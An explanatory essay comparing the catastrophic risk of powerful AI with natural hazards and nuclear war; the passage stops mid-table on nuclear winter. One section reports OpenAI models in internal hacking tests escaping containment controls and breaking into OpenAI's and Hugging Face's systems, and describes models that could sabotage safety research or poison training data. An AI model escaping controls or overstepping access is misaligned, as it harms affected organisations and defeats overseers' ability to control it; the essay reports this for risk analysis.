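# Careful or Rushed Deployment of Powerful AI, and How Its Risk Compares with War and Natural Disaster

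## What counts as a threat to civilisation, and what does it mean to race?

The study of global catastrophic risk covers events that could kill a large share of humanity, wreck civilisation or end the human species. War and natural disaster are its oldest subjects. People have always lived with the threat of asteroids, supervolcanoes and plagues. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) traces warnings of man-made extinction back to the 1950s, when Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell spoke out about nuclear weapons. Artificial intelligence (AI) became a subject later, out of concern that companies or states will build systems more capable than people and lose control of them, or that somebody will use such systems to do enormous harm.

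In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the danger of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such ...". According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies that build the most capable systems. Meta's leaders did not sign. The organisers deliberately kept the text short. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they explained that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they hoped to open up discussion.

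The short sentence is about priority and contains no probability, so someone could sign it while thinking extinction by AI is much less likely, or much more likely, than extinction by nuclear war. The Center made a bolder claim in the headline of its press release, that the risk is "on scale with nuclear war", but the signatures alone do not establish this.

How does the danger AI poses to civilisation compare with the danger from war and natural catastrophes? Can developers keep to their present pace and still deploy AI carefully, under public rules? Both answers matter in deciding whether war and natural catastrophes are a reason to build powerful AI sooner, since it might help against them, or to take more time over it.

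### Four outcomes, from disaster to extinction

People who compare these dangers often have different outcomes in mind, and the ranking can turn over when the outcome changes.

The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed 50 to 100 million people, according to figures repeated in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025). Few events in history have killed more people. But the world's population was then roughly 1.8 billion, so the pandemic killed about 3 to 6% of it.

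That falls short of a global catastrophe, if the term means an event that kills more than 10% of the people alive, which today would be more than 800 million deaths. Forecasting surveys usually add a time limit of five years. Grey and Segerie also draw their line at about 10%, yet they list the 1918 pandemic as an example, and such loose usage is not unusual. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review from Cambridge, notes that global catastrophic risk has no single precise definition. Before comparing forecasts, it helps to check what threshold each forecaster had in mind.

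Civilisational collapse is the breakdown of states, trade and industry across most of the world. Mass death does not guarantee it. The Black Death killed a third of Europe's people, far more than 10%, yet the continent's kingdoms, towns and markets survived. Collapse could also come with fewer deaths, at least at first, if a disaster struck power grids, long supply chains or other systems that a modern economy depends on.

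Extinction is the death of everyone, so a hazard can rank high as a cause of collapse but low as a cause of extinction. A large nuclear war, the usual example, might destroy the governments and industries of most rich countries while leaving many millions of survivors, some of them far from any target. Climate change could also do terrible harm without causing extinction. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), told the interviewer Andy Fitch that he found it hard to see how even very severe warming would destroy humanity, because there is no clear mechanism by which it would kill everyone. He still would not put humanity's chance of surviving such warming above about 99%. Asteroids have killed almost nobody in recorded history, so they hardly register in a ranking by past deaths, but a big enough one could kill everybody.

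A further term, existential catastrophe, can apply at more than one of these levels. It means either human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers and rejects a simpler definition that counts only extinction. One problem is that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so the usual definitions specify *premature* extinction. The second part of the definition covers futures in which people survive. Ord gave Fitch two examples: a ruined planet where survivors remain foragers for ever, and a totalitarian regime that rules the whole world and cannot be overthrown. Whether a collapse counts as existential therefore depends on whether humanity recovers, and Grey and Segerie note an argument that a collapse without any recovery is extremely unlikely.

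This matters more for AI than for the older dangers. If AI systems acted against people's wishes and nobody could correct or stop them any longer (known as loss of control), the result could be permanent without being deadly, and a death toll would not reflect it. Measured by deaths so far, AI is a minor hazard and war is a far greater one. Grey and Segerie cite a database of more than 1,000 incidents in which AI caused harm or nearly did, and the typical entries are car crashes and biased hiring. The case for ranking AI alongside war rests on outcomes that have never happened.

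### From a yearly chance to a chance per century

Some estimates of risk come per year and others per century, so comparing them takes a conversion. The hazard rate is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given period, usually a year, provided that it has not happened already. Call it p. The chance of getting through one year is then 1 − p. If the rate stays the same, the chance of getting through a hundred years is (1 − p) multiplied by itself a hundred times, and the chance of at least one catastrophe in the century is whatever remains:

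1 − (1 − p)^100

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay on the timing of superintelligent AI, assumes for illustration a background extinction rate of 0.1% a year. If p is 0.1%, the chance of surviving a century is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%, so the chance of catastrophe is about 9.5%. Multiplying 0.1% by a hundred gives 10%, which is close enough for most purposes. This shortcut fails at higher rates. At 1% a year, the chance of catastrophe over a century is about 63%, but multiplying gives 100%.

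Hazard rates change over time. The chance of nuclear war, for instance, was presumably higher in some weeks of the Cold War than in others. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) accounts for this by plotting the rate over time and taking the area under the curve. The chance of survival is *e* (about 2.718) raised to minus that area. For example, fifty years at 0.1% a year and fifty at 0.3% give an area of 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.2, so the chance of survival is about 82%. If the rate never falls below some fixed level above zero, however small, catastrophe is eventually certain, so a long future requires the rate to fall towards zero.

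The calculation is only as reliable as the hazard rate used in it. Ord suggested to Fitch that establishing a 1% chance by experiment might take a thousand trials and at least ten bad results. Nobody can run such trials on human extinction, so hazard rates for events like this are judgements from indirect evidence rather than measurements, even when they are written with a decimal point.

### Dangers that accumulate and dangers met once

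The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the academic study of existential risk with a 2002 article. *Superintelligence* (2014), his later book, draws a distinction that matters for deciding whether to hurry the deployment of powerful AI.

A *state risk* is a danger that accumulates for as long as a situation lasts. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid strike. With no means of deflection, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is one more year in which it could happen. The main man-made case is living with nuclear weapons. Each year that states keep their arsenals brings some chance of war, by decision or by mistake. Leaving that situation ten years earlier would avoid ten years of that risk, which is why a state risk gives us a reason to get out quickly.

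A *transition risk* is a danger incurred once, in passing to something new. Bostrom called it step risk, but Ord's term has since become common. The leading example is building the first superhuman AI, one that outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. The danger is over once people get the first such system right, but they may have no second attempt if they get it badly wrong. Waiting does not by itself add to this risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare one version of the idea to Russian roulette. Suppose there are three dangerous experiments ahead, each with a 2% chance of disaster. The total risk is about 5.9% whether people run them over three years or thirty, but skipping one would lower it.

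A year spent on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, may make the first superhuman system less dangerous if the work is done before that system is built, so the date of its arrival can matter. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) explains that delay gives more time for alignment but also lets state risks accumulate.

A threat can belong to both categories. Inventing the atomic bomb was a transition risk, and keeping it is a state risk. McAleese reasons that total risk from AI would probably stop growing after the first superintelligence, because either a catastrophe has occurred or an aligned system can prevent all later ones. That is a lot to expect of one system. If instead many companies and governments own powerful AI, and any of them might misuse it or lose control of it in any year, then AI is also a state risk, and the danger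 continues after the transition.

War can also be a *risk factor*, Ord's term for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without having to be one itself. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give the standard example of a war between great powers, which might push governments to use or develop weapons they otherwise wouldn't.

### Why danger can begin before release

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of current capability. Some organisations measure how that limit moves. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on an index of general capability rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the change around April 2024.

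Such a model passes through three stages. In *training*, a developer's computers adjust a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model performs well. The weights are a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. *Internal deployment* is the company's use of the model for its own work, before or without public release. *Public release* gives outsiders access. The stages overlap in practice. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts it as internal deployment when a model already on sale does sensitive work inside the company, such as generating training data or evaluating other models. The paper also cites Anthropic's statement that its staff used its Mythos model widely in the later stages of the model's development.

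Testing before release is enough for most products but not for AI models, which can cause harm before they are released. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, explains how. A thief can steal the model's weights, employees can misuse it in secret, or the model itself may pursue goals that its developers did not intend, while it works on the company's systems or even during training. Charnock and colleagues add that a model doing research inside the company could corrupt safety studies or poison its successor's training data, so the harm could outlast the model.

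OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, several of the company's models got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet during internal tests of their hacking ability. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main driver was a research model that existed only inside OpenAI. The incident is good evidence that a model can harm outsiders before any outsider has access to it, and that testing a model for danger can itself be dangerous. The models were running with reduced safeguards, so little can be inferred about how a released product behaves.

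The stages also differ in how reversible they are. METR notes that a company can withdraw a public service or stop using a model internally. But once the weights exist, they remain worth stealing, even if nobody runs them. METR still considers tests before release necessary, but it also wants developers to test earlier, at the latest before a model is widely used inside the company.

### Careful deployment, racing and pacing

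*Careful deployment* applies to every step that widens a model's reach, not just its initial release. Before each step, the developer looks for dangerous capabilities, puts matching safeguards in place, and is able and willing to hold back if those safeguards are inadequate. Release can also be limited or staged. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual release, access for approved users only, and hosted access, in which customers use the model on machines that the company controls. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after government officials judged the model's capabilities worrying, so OpenAI's caution was not wholly voluntary.

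*Racing* is competition in which each developer or state speeds up because it fears that another will reach powerful AI first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to a situation in game theory where each side does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both held back. A developer in that position can keep up a pace it knows is unwise.

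*Pacing* means slowing, but not necessarily halting, the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the signatories did not call for a stop or a pause.

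The signatories included the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, which compete with one another. A company can favour careful deployment and race at the same time, and OpenAI did both within a few weeks. It paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face incident, then released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, which brought large gains in science, coding and cybersecurity. Days later Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Pachocki may well have been sincere. In a prisoner's dilemma, even a sincerely worried developer would be expected to keep up its speed, so a developer's stated concern is weak evidence that it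 will slow down.

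## How dangerous are natural catastrophes?

Humanity has survived asteroids, eruptions and disease for a very long time, which limits how deadly natural hazards can be in total, including any not yet discovered.

### What 200,000 years of survival rule out

If natural hazards carry the same chance, m, of wiping out humanity every year, the chance of surviving T years is (1 − m)^T. Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If m were 1 in 87,000, the chance of lasting that long would be

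(1 − 1/87,000)^200,000 ≈ 0.10

or about 10%. If m were 1 in 14,000, it would be about one in a million. Humanity did last that long, so 1 in 14,000 is almost certainly too high, and 1 in 87,000 is probably too high as well.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, published both figures as ceilings on the natural extinction rate. They also worked out what longer records would imply:

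| Start of the record | Years survived | Yearly rate that leaves a 10% chance of surviving so long | Yearly rate that leaves a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans (Ethiopian fossils) | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans (Moroccan fossils) | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 256,000 | 1 in 42,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

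The bottom row gives the tightest ceiling but is the easiest to question, because a genus survives as long as any one of its species does, and every human species except ours has died out. As a rough check, fossils indicate that the typical species on the human branch lasted 620,000 to 970,000 years, depending on how researchers correct for gaps in the record. That suggests an annual extinction rate not far from 1 in 870,000.

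An annual risk of 1 in 87,000 comes to about 0.11% over a century, and 1 in 870,000 to about 0.01%. Both are upper bounds, so the true rate could be lower than either. Ord's estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from all natural causes, which McAleese quotes, is about 1 in 10,000 per century, close to the second bound.

### Can survivors trust their own record?

One worry about this argument is that only survivors can look back. Tegmark and Bostrom argued in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005) that the Earth's long survival does not show that world-destroying events are rare, because observers can only find themselves in places that happened to escape them. If the same holds for our species, any scientist would find a long record without extinction, however dangerous the world had been.

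Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled a species that must pass some further step after it first appears, such as developing language or science, before it can study its own past. If that step comes by chance, at a constant rate, it distorts the record very little. However slow the step, the ceiling on the yearly extinction chance rises only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000, or from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000. This is because where extinction comes fast, the few species that reach science must have reached it fast. With a yearly extinction chance of 1 in 1,000, such a species would typically look back on about 1,000 years of history, whereas humans look back on about 200,000.

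The argument fails if science always takes nearly 200,000 years to develop. Every species able to ask the question would then have a record about as long as ours, and we could learn nothing about the risk from its length. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, but such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago, so human development does not seem to have followed a fixed timetable. They also looked at other mammals, whose extinctions don't affect whether anyone exists to count them. One of the higher estimates of the mammal extinction rate is about 1 in 560,000 per species per year, well below the main ceiling.

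Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the record needs no correction. A hypothetical Martian scientist, who would exist even if humanity had died out, could reasonably conclude from 200,000 years of human survival that the risk is low, and a human scientist has essentially the same evidence. Thomas argues that the correction is mistaken because it takes the arrival of scientists as given, when their arrival is itself evidence that extinction is rare. Once it is counted as evidence, the probability of the record is F × e^(−mT), where F is the chance that a species which survives for T years has produced scientists by then. F does not depend on the extinction rate m, so it cancels when two rates are compared, and the original ceilings still hold.

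Part of Thomas's case rests on a disputed view of how people should reason about their own place in the world. Even if Thomas is wrong, the upper limits on the risk barely change, unless science really does progress on a fixed timetable.

### Civilisation has a much shorter record

The bound covers only extinction, and only from hazards that have stayed constant or become less deadly. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, objects that it therefore tells us little about the collapse of civilisation. Organised civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, so T = 10,000 in the same formula. A collapse rate of 1 in 4,300 a year, or a little over 2% a century, would then give civilisation a 10% chance of surviving this long. Under the one-in-a-million standard, the ceiling is about 1 in 720 a year, or 13% a century. For an industrial economy, which is perhaps 200 years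 old, the 10% ceiling is 1 in 87 a year, which rules out almost nothing.

These figures are also upper bounds, not estimates. Baum cites a formula that puts the failure rate of something that has never failed at 1 divided by three times the length of its record. It gives about 1 in 600,000 a year for human extinction. For 10,000 years of civilisation it would give 1 in 30,000 a year, or 0.3% a century. A short record cannot rule out a high risk, but it is not evidence of one. Nuclear weapons and AI also lack a long record that would be reassuring, but this does not show that they are dangerous.

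Civilisations have collapsed regionally. The Western Roman Empire broke up in the fifth century, and many Maya cities emptied in the ninth. These cases show that people can survive the failure of a complex society and later build new ones. But most of those people were farmers, who could feed themselves without a state, and other civilisations carried on elsewhere with their knowledge and crops intact. A worldwide collapse would leave no unharmed region to learn from or trade with. On the other hand, a connected world can ship grain to a region whose harvest has failed, which may stop a local disaster from becoming a collapse.

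Contact between societies can also cause disasters. *Extinction of the human species* cites an estimate that epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas after European colonists brought new diseases. Even these epidemics did not cause extinction, though they helped to destroy whole states.

### Asteroids and comets

An asteroid at least 1 km across hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years, and one at least 5 km across about once in 6 million, according to figures that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected. A large impact can start fires across the globe, damage the ozone layer and reduce temperature and rainfall, so survivors might face famine.

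Nobody has a dependable estimate of how many people an asteroid impact would kill. Astronomy (2025) gives 1 km as the size threshold for a global catastrophe. Baum (2018), in *Uncertain human consequences in asteroid risk analysis and the global catastrophe threshold*, considers the effects on people so uncertain that policy should assume global environmental effects from any asteroid of 100 metres or more. An asteroid about 140 metres across can devastate a region, which could kill millions of people if the region is crowded, or few or none if it is remote. An asteroid about 10 km across, like the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs, might kill everybody, although some scholars expect a few populations to survive.

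Astronomers have removed most of the danger from large asteroids by finding them and checking their paths. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) counts 874 larger than 1 km, with an estimated 50 left to find. The long-run average implies a 1 in 5,000 chance of an impact by one this large per century, but *Extinction of the human species* puts the chance for the coming century at 1 in 120,000. The search for smaller asteroids is much further behind. NASA had found 11,373 larger than 140 metres and expected another 14,000. NASA OIG, the agency's inspector general, notes that Congress had directed it to find 90% of them by 2020. EarthSky reports that the European Space Agency (ESA) plans an infrared telescope for the mid-2030s to detect asteroids approaching from the Sun's direction, which ground-based telescopes cannot see. Comets from the outer solar system are harder to catalogue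 in advance, because some arrive with only months or a few years of warning.

Detecting an asteroid helps most if someone can then move it. In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid 151 metres wide, and shortened its orbit around a larger companion by 33 minutes, much more than predicted. ESA's Hera probe sent back close-up images of Dimorphos in November 2026. IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026) reports that the crater spans the asteroid's entire width, that the asteroid is tumbling chaotically, and that hundreds of boulders orbit the pair. Hera's mission scientist told Reuters that engineers need such details before they can use the method on another asteroid (*New images reveal crater on asteroid struck by DART spacecraft*, The Straits Times, 2026).

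NASA's DART test showed that a spacecraft can push an asteroid, but also that engineers could not yet predict how far the asteroid would move. An asteroid 1 km across would have almost 300 times the volume of Dimorphos, the one DART hit. The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that no deflection system was ready for use.

### Very large eruptions

A super-eruption throws out at least a trillion tonnes of material. Such eruptions happen about once every 17,000 years according to a recent estimate, or a 0.6% chance per century, whereas an older estimate was once every 1.1 million years. The main danger to people far away comes from sulphur, which rises into the stratosphere and forms droplets that block sunlight for months or years. This cools the ground, reduces rainfall and can ruin harvests.

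The eruption of Toba, in what is now Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago was the largest of the past two million years. Later evidence points to a milder effect on humanity than the near-extinction that early work suggested. Archaeologists have found communities in South Africa that thrived before and after the eruption, and Baum cites climate modelling in which temperatures fell by less than 4°C in the parts of Africa where people lived. Humanity also survived three other super-eruptions that Baum lists from the past 100,000 years.

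Smaller eruptions may matter more to civilisation because they are much more frequent. According to *Four Global Catastrophic Risks*, eruptions one step below that size happen on average at least once every few hundred years. The last was Tambora in 1815. It killed tens of thousands of people in the surrounding islands, and harvests failed in Europe and North America the following summer. The world is far richer now, but it has about eight times as many people to feed. The death toll from a repeat would depend heavily on food stocks and on whether exporting countries kept selling. Nobody has worked out how big an eruption would have to be to cause collapse.

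An eruption's location could matter as much as its size. In 2010 the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull threw out about one 20,000th as much material as Toba and still shut down air travel across northern Europe. Lara Mani and colleagues, whose work Baum summarises, identified seven places where an eruption could do outsized harm, including the Strait of Malacca, a major shipping route, and Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's computer chips.

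Monitoring can give people near a volcano time to leave, but it cannot keep sulphur out of the stratosphere, so the world has to rely on food reserves and alternative crops to protect against the global effects. RAND, an American research institute, found in 2024 that global catastrophic risk was rising overall, but did not expect an increase from supervolcanoes or asteroids.

### Natural pandemics

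Disease is the natural hazard most likely to kill a very large number of people soon. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) gave a 22% chance that a natural pandemic would kill over a million people in at least one of the next ten years, almost the same as its 23% for war. An older estimate by Fan and colleagues puts the chance of a pandemic that kills 0.1% of humanity, or about 8 million people today, at 1.6% per year, which comes to 80% over a century. COVID-19 had killed more than 0.1% of humanity by January 2022, according to one estimate that includes undocumented deaths.

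A global catastrophe would have to be a hundred times deadlier. Even the 1918 influenza was not that deadly. By the lowest estimates, it killed about 1% of the world's population, which today would be some 80 million people. A pandemic could also do harm indirectly. If enough workers fell ill or stayed at home, supply chains could break and food might not reach the shops.

In *Extinction of the human species*, Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh says he knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction. The disease would have to reach nearly everyone, then kill or sterilise almost all of them. Baum draws on David Manheim's argument that humanity's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety from disease than from asteroids. A disease might have wiped out an isolated prehistoric group without leaving a trace, but the same disease could now spread around the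 world.

The bound does not account for the effect of modern travel on natural disease, but that effect would have to be large to produce a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that modern conditions must have multiplied the danger by at least 14 to reach that level, and by 870 under the tightest bound. Medicine and public health have meanwhile reduced the danger. The bound does not cover engineered pathogens.

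Governments are still building defences against pandemics. In May 2025, the member states of the World Health Organization adopted an agreement on preventing and responding to them, but left the terms for sharing pathogen samples, and the vaccines made from those samples, to a later annex.

### Severe solar storms

A severe solar storm would have harmed almost nobody before the industrial age. The Sun sometimes throws out a huge cloud of charged material. If the cloud hits the Earth's magnetic field, it can drive electric currents through power lines and other long conductors and disrupt satellites, pipelines, railways and aviation.

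The standard example of a severe solar storm is the Carrington event of 1859, which disrupted telegraph systems. Baum gives three estimates of how often storms of that size occur: once in 100, 150 or 500 years. This implies a chance of 18% to 63% of at least one in a century. Studies of a repeat today disagree widely, with the highest estimates reaching trillions of dollars in damage and several years of recovery. There is no reliable estimate of the death toll. Any large number of deaths would come indirectly, from long power cuts that stop water pumps, refrigeration and hospital equipment. Baum finds no suggestion of collapse in existing work but notes that nobody has studied the question explicitly. Stronger storms struck in 660 BCE, 775 CE and 994 CE, and the effect of one that size on a modern grid is even less certain.

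With warning, grid operators can reduce the strain on vulnerable equipment before the cloud arrives. In September 2025 the United States launched SWFO-L1, an observatory that watches for such clouds from about 1.5 million km from Earth, in the direction of the Sun.

Solar storms and small asteroids are also dangerous because armed forces may mistake them for an attack. In 1967 a solar storm interfered with an American missile-warning radar, and US forces suspected Soviet jamming. Baum counts seven occasions between 1990 and 2018 when an asteroid or meteor prompted some military reaction. None led to war, but an event too small to do much damage itself could have caused enormous harm by starting one.

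### Catastrophe without extinction

The Black Death killed perhaps a tenth of the world's people in the fourteenth century, so at least one natural event in the past thousand years has come close to the threshold for a global catastrophe, although it took somewhat longer than five years. One such event every thousand years would mean a chance of nearly 10% per century. One event is far too few to establish a rate, and conditions have changed. Antibiotics can now cure plague, but aircraft can carry a new virus to every continent within days. Even if the true figure is only 1% per century, a natural global catastrophe is about a hundred times as likely as a natural existential catastrophe, by Ord's estimate.

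Researchers disagree about how much this adds to existential risk. Bostrom and Ord think that survivors of a collapse would very probably rebuild, while a more detailed analysis by Baum and colleagues is less optimistic. Suppose, for illustration, that natural hazards have a 1% chance of causing civilisational collapse this century. If survivors failed to recover in one case out of ten, the existential risk from this route would be 0.1%, ten times Ord's figure for all natural causes. If they failed in one case out of a thousand, it would be 0.001%, which would add very little. We cannot tell from humanity's long record of survival which rate is closer to the truth, because no worldwide civilisation has yet collapsed.

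## How dangerous is war?

World War II killed about 80 million people, or about 3.5% of the world's population. That is well below the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe, but a future nuclear war could exceed it. The danger depends on five factors: the chance of a war between great powers, the chance that it turns nuclear, the deaths from blast and fallout, the deaths from famine afterwards, and the chance that the survivors fail to recover. There have been many wars but only two nuclear attacks and no nuclear famine, so there is less evidence for each successive factor.

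### Have large wars become rarer?

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that war has declined along with most other kinds of violence. The main evidence that large wars have declined is the Long Peace, the period since 1945 in which the strongest states have not fought each other on a scale close to that of the world wars. Pinker gives much of the credit to trade, democracy and international organisations.

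In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested whether the Long Peace has lasted long enough to count as a trend. He used the record of wars between states from 1823 to 2003 to build models in which the underlying danger of war never changes. Quiet periods like the one after 1945 were not unusual in these models, nor were violent periods like the thirty years before it. The peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it could be distinguished from chance. This does not refute Pinker, because very large wars are so rare that a real change in 1945 could be undetectable in the statistics for a century or more.

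The political scientist Bear Braumoeller was more pessimistic. *Only the Dead* (2019) distinguishes how often states start conflicts from how likely wars are to escalate. Braumoeller found that states started fewer conflicts after the Cold War, but he saw no steady decline over the two centuries before that, and no sign that wars had become less likely to escalate.

War deaths follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme cases are far more common than they would be for something like human height. Nobody is ten times as tall as the average person, but some wars are thousands of times as deadly as the typical one. For wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, Clauset found that the share of wars with at least x deaths falls roughly in proportion to

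x^(−0.53)

A tenfold rise in x multiplies that share by 10^(−0.53), or about 0.3, so wars at least ten times as deadly are about 30% as common. Most of the deaths therefore come from a handful of wars, and we can learn little about the next large war from decades of small ones. The formula also cannot hold for wars of every size, because it implies that a war a hundred times as deadly as World War II, which would kill everybody, is about a twelfth as frequent as one like World War II. Hardly anyone believes that, but no recorded war is large enough to show where the pattern breaks down.

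### Arsenals and treaties in late 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year, but Donald Trump ignored the offer and wanted a new treaty that included China, which refuses to take part. Both sides said they were still observing the limits when the treaty expired, but there was no working system of checks because inspections had stopped in 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and never resumed.

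The United States and Russia each have roughly 4,000 warheads, about 1,700 of them deployed, according to estimates in Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). China has more than 600 and may have about 1,000 by 2030. No treaty now prevents the United States or Russia from deploying more of its reserve warheads.

Talks on a replacement had still not begun in late September, when the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). A few signs are better. In February, the American and Russian armed forces agreed to restore a high-level channel that had been closed since 2021. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear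 Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*).

Several conflicts involve nuclear-armed states. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) lists Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Israel's military operations in Iran and several other countries, and repeated border crises between India and Pakistan. Russian, Ukrainian and American delegations were discussing a settlement of the war in Ukraine on the day New START expired.

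### What forecasters expect by 2045

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), published before the treaty expired, reports the largest survey of experts on nuclear risk. Williams, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute and partner organisations asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts) to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. Experts needed at least five years of relevant work, or two years and a graduate degree. The typical participant spent nine hours on two questionnaires and wrote about 4,200 words explaining their forecasts.

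The median expert put the chance at 5% and the median superforecaster at 1%. In a separate sample of 401 members of the public, the median was 10%. The experts disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers ranging from 1% to 18.5%. If the yearly rate stayed constant, the expert and superforecaster medians would come to about 22% and 5% over a century. Ten million deaths is about 0.12% of humanity. A global catastrophe would have to be about eighty times as deadly, so these are not forecasts of one.

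Williams and colleagues also asked how likely various events were before 2030, and how each would change the forecast for 2045:

| Event before 2030 | Median expert | Median superforecaster | Expert's forecast for 2045 multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 500 deaths in a year in fighting between Russia and the United States | 5% | 1.8% | 3.1 |
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 19% | 2.3 |
| Over 500 deaths in a year in fighting between China and the United States | 10% | 6% | 1.8 |
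| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 30% | 1.5 |
| Over 500 deaths in a year in fighting between India and Pakistan | 20% | 6.5% | 1.4 |

Fighting between Russia and the United States raises the forecast most, but a Chinese invasion of Taiwan may matter more because it is five times as likely. If one person held all the expert median forecasts, more than half of that person's 5% risk estimate would fall in futures where China invades Taiwan by 2030. Yet when participants divided the risk directly among rivalries, they gave the largest share to Russia and NATO, so the medians do not form one consistent view.

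Experts and superforecasters differed most over the risk of a mistaken launch. The median expert put the chance that a state would launch nuclear weapons by 2030 in the false belief that it was under attack at 1.3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.1%. One close call came in 1983, when Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, received a false alarm of an American attack and decided not to pass it on. Tegmark (2015), in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, guesses that a nuclear war would most likely begin by accident. But it is hard to estimate a probability from such incidents, because nobody knows how many more safeguards would have had to fail in 1983 before a launch.

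Nobody has shown that people can forecast such events decades ahead. The evidence for superforecasters' skill comes mostly from questions that resolved within six months. In a 2005 survey, the median security expert put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 20%. No attack occurred, but there would be an 80% chance of that even if the estimate was right. The 2024 participants thought the risk could be reduced. The median expert expected six policies together to halve it. One of these was a secure crisis line between the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, which the median expert gave only a 15% chance of being adopted.

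### From burning cities to failed harvests

A nuclear war could kill far more people through hunger than through explosions, and many of those who starved would be in countries that took no part. The mechanism is called nuclear winter, and it has four steps.

First, nuclear explosions set cities on fire. The flash can ignite material kilometres away, and the blast damages buildings and starts more fires. If there is enough fuel and little wind, the fires may merge into a firestorm, with a powerful column of hot air rising from its centre.

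Second, the column carries soot upwards. In the lower atmosphere, rain and contact with the ground remove soot within days or weeks. In the stratosphere there is no rain and the air mixes slowly, so soot can stay for years. Because soot is black, sunlight heats it and the air around it, which lifts the soot higher.

Third, the soot spreads around the world and blocks sunlight. The land cools quickly, the oceans more slowly, and rainfall decreases. Tegmark describes a simulation of a full-scale war between the United States and Russia in which the first two summers were about 20°C colder across much of the main farmland of North America, Europe, Russia and China.

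Fourth, harvests fail. In 2022, modellers led from Rutgers University in New Jersey combined climate, crop and fishery models to estimate how many people would be left without food. Their scenarios include these three, in which the explosive power of each weapon is in kilotons, or thousands of tonnes of TNT (the Hiroshima bomb was about 15):

| War | Weapons used on cities | Soot in the stratosphere | Direct deaths | Fall in crop calories | People without food after two years |
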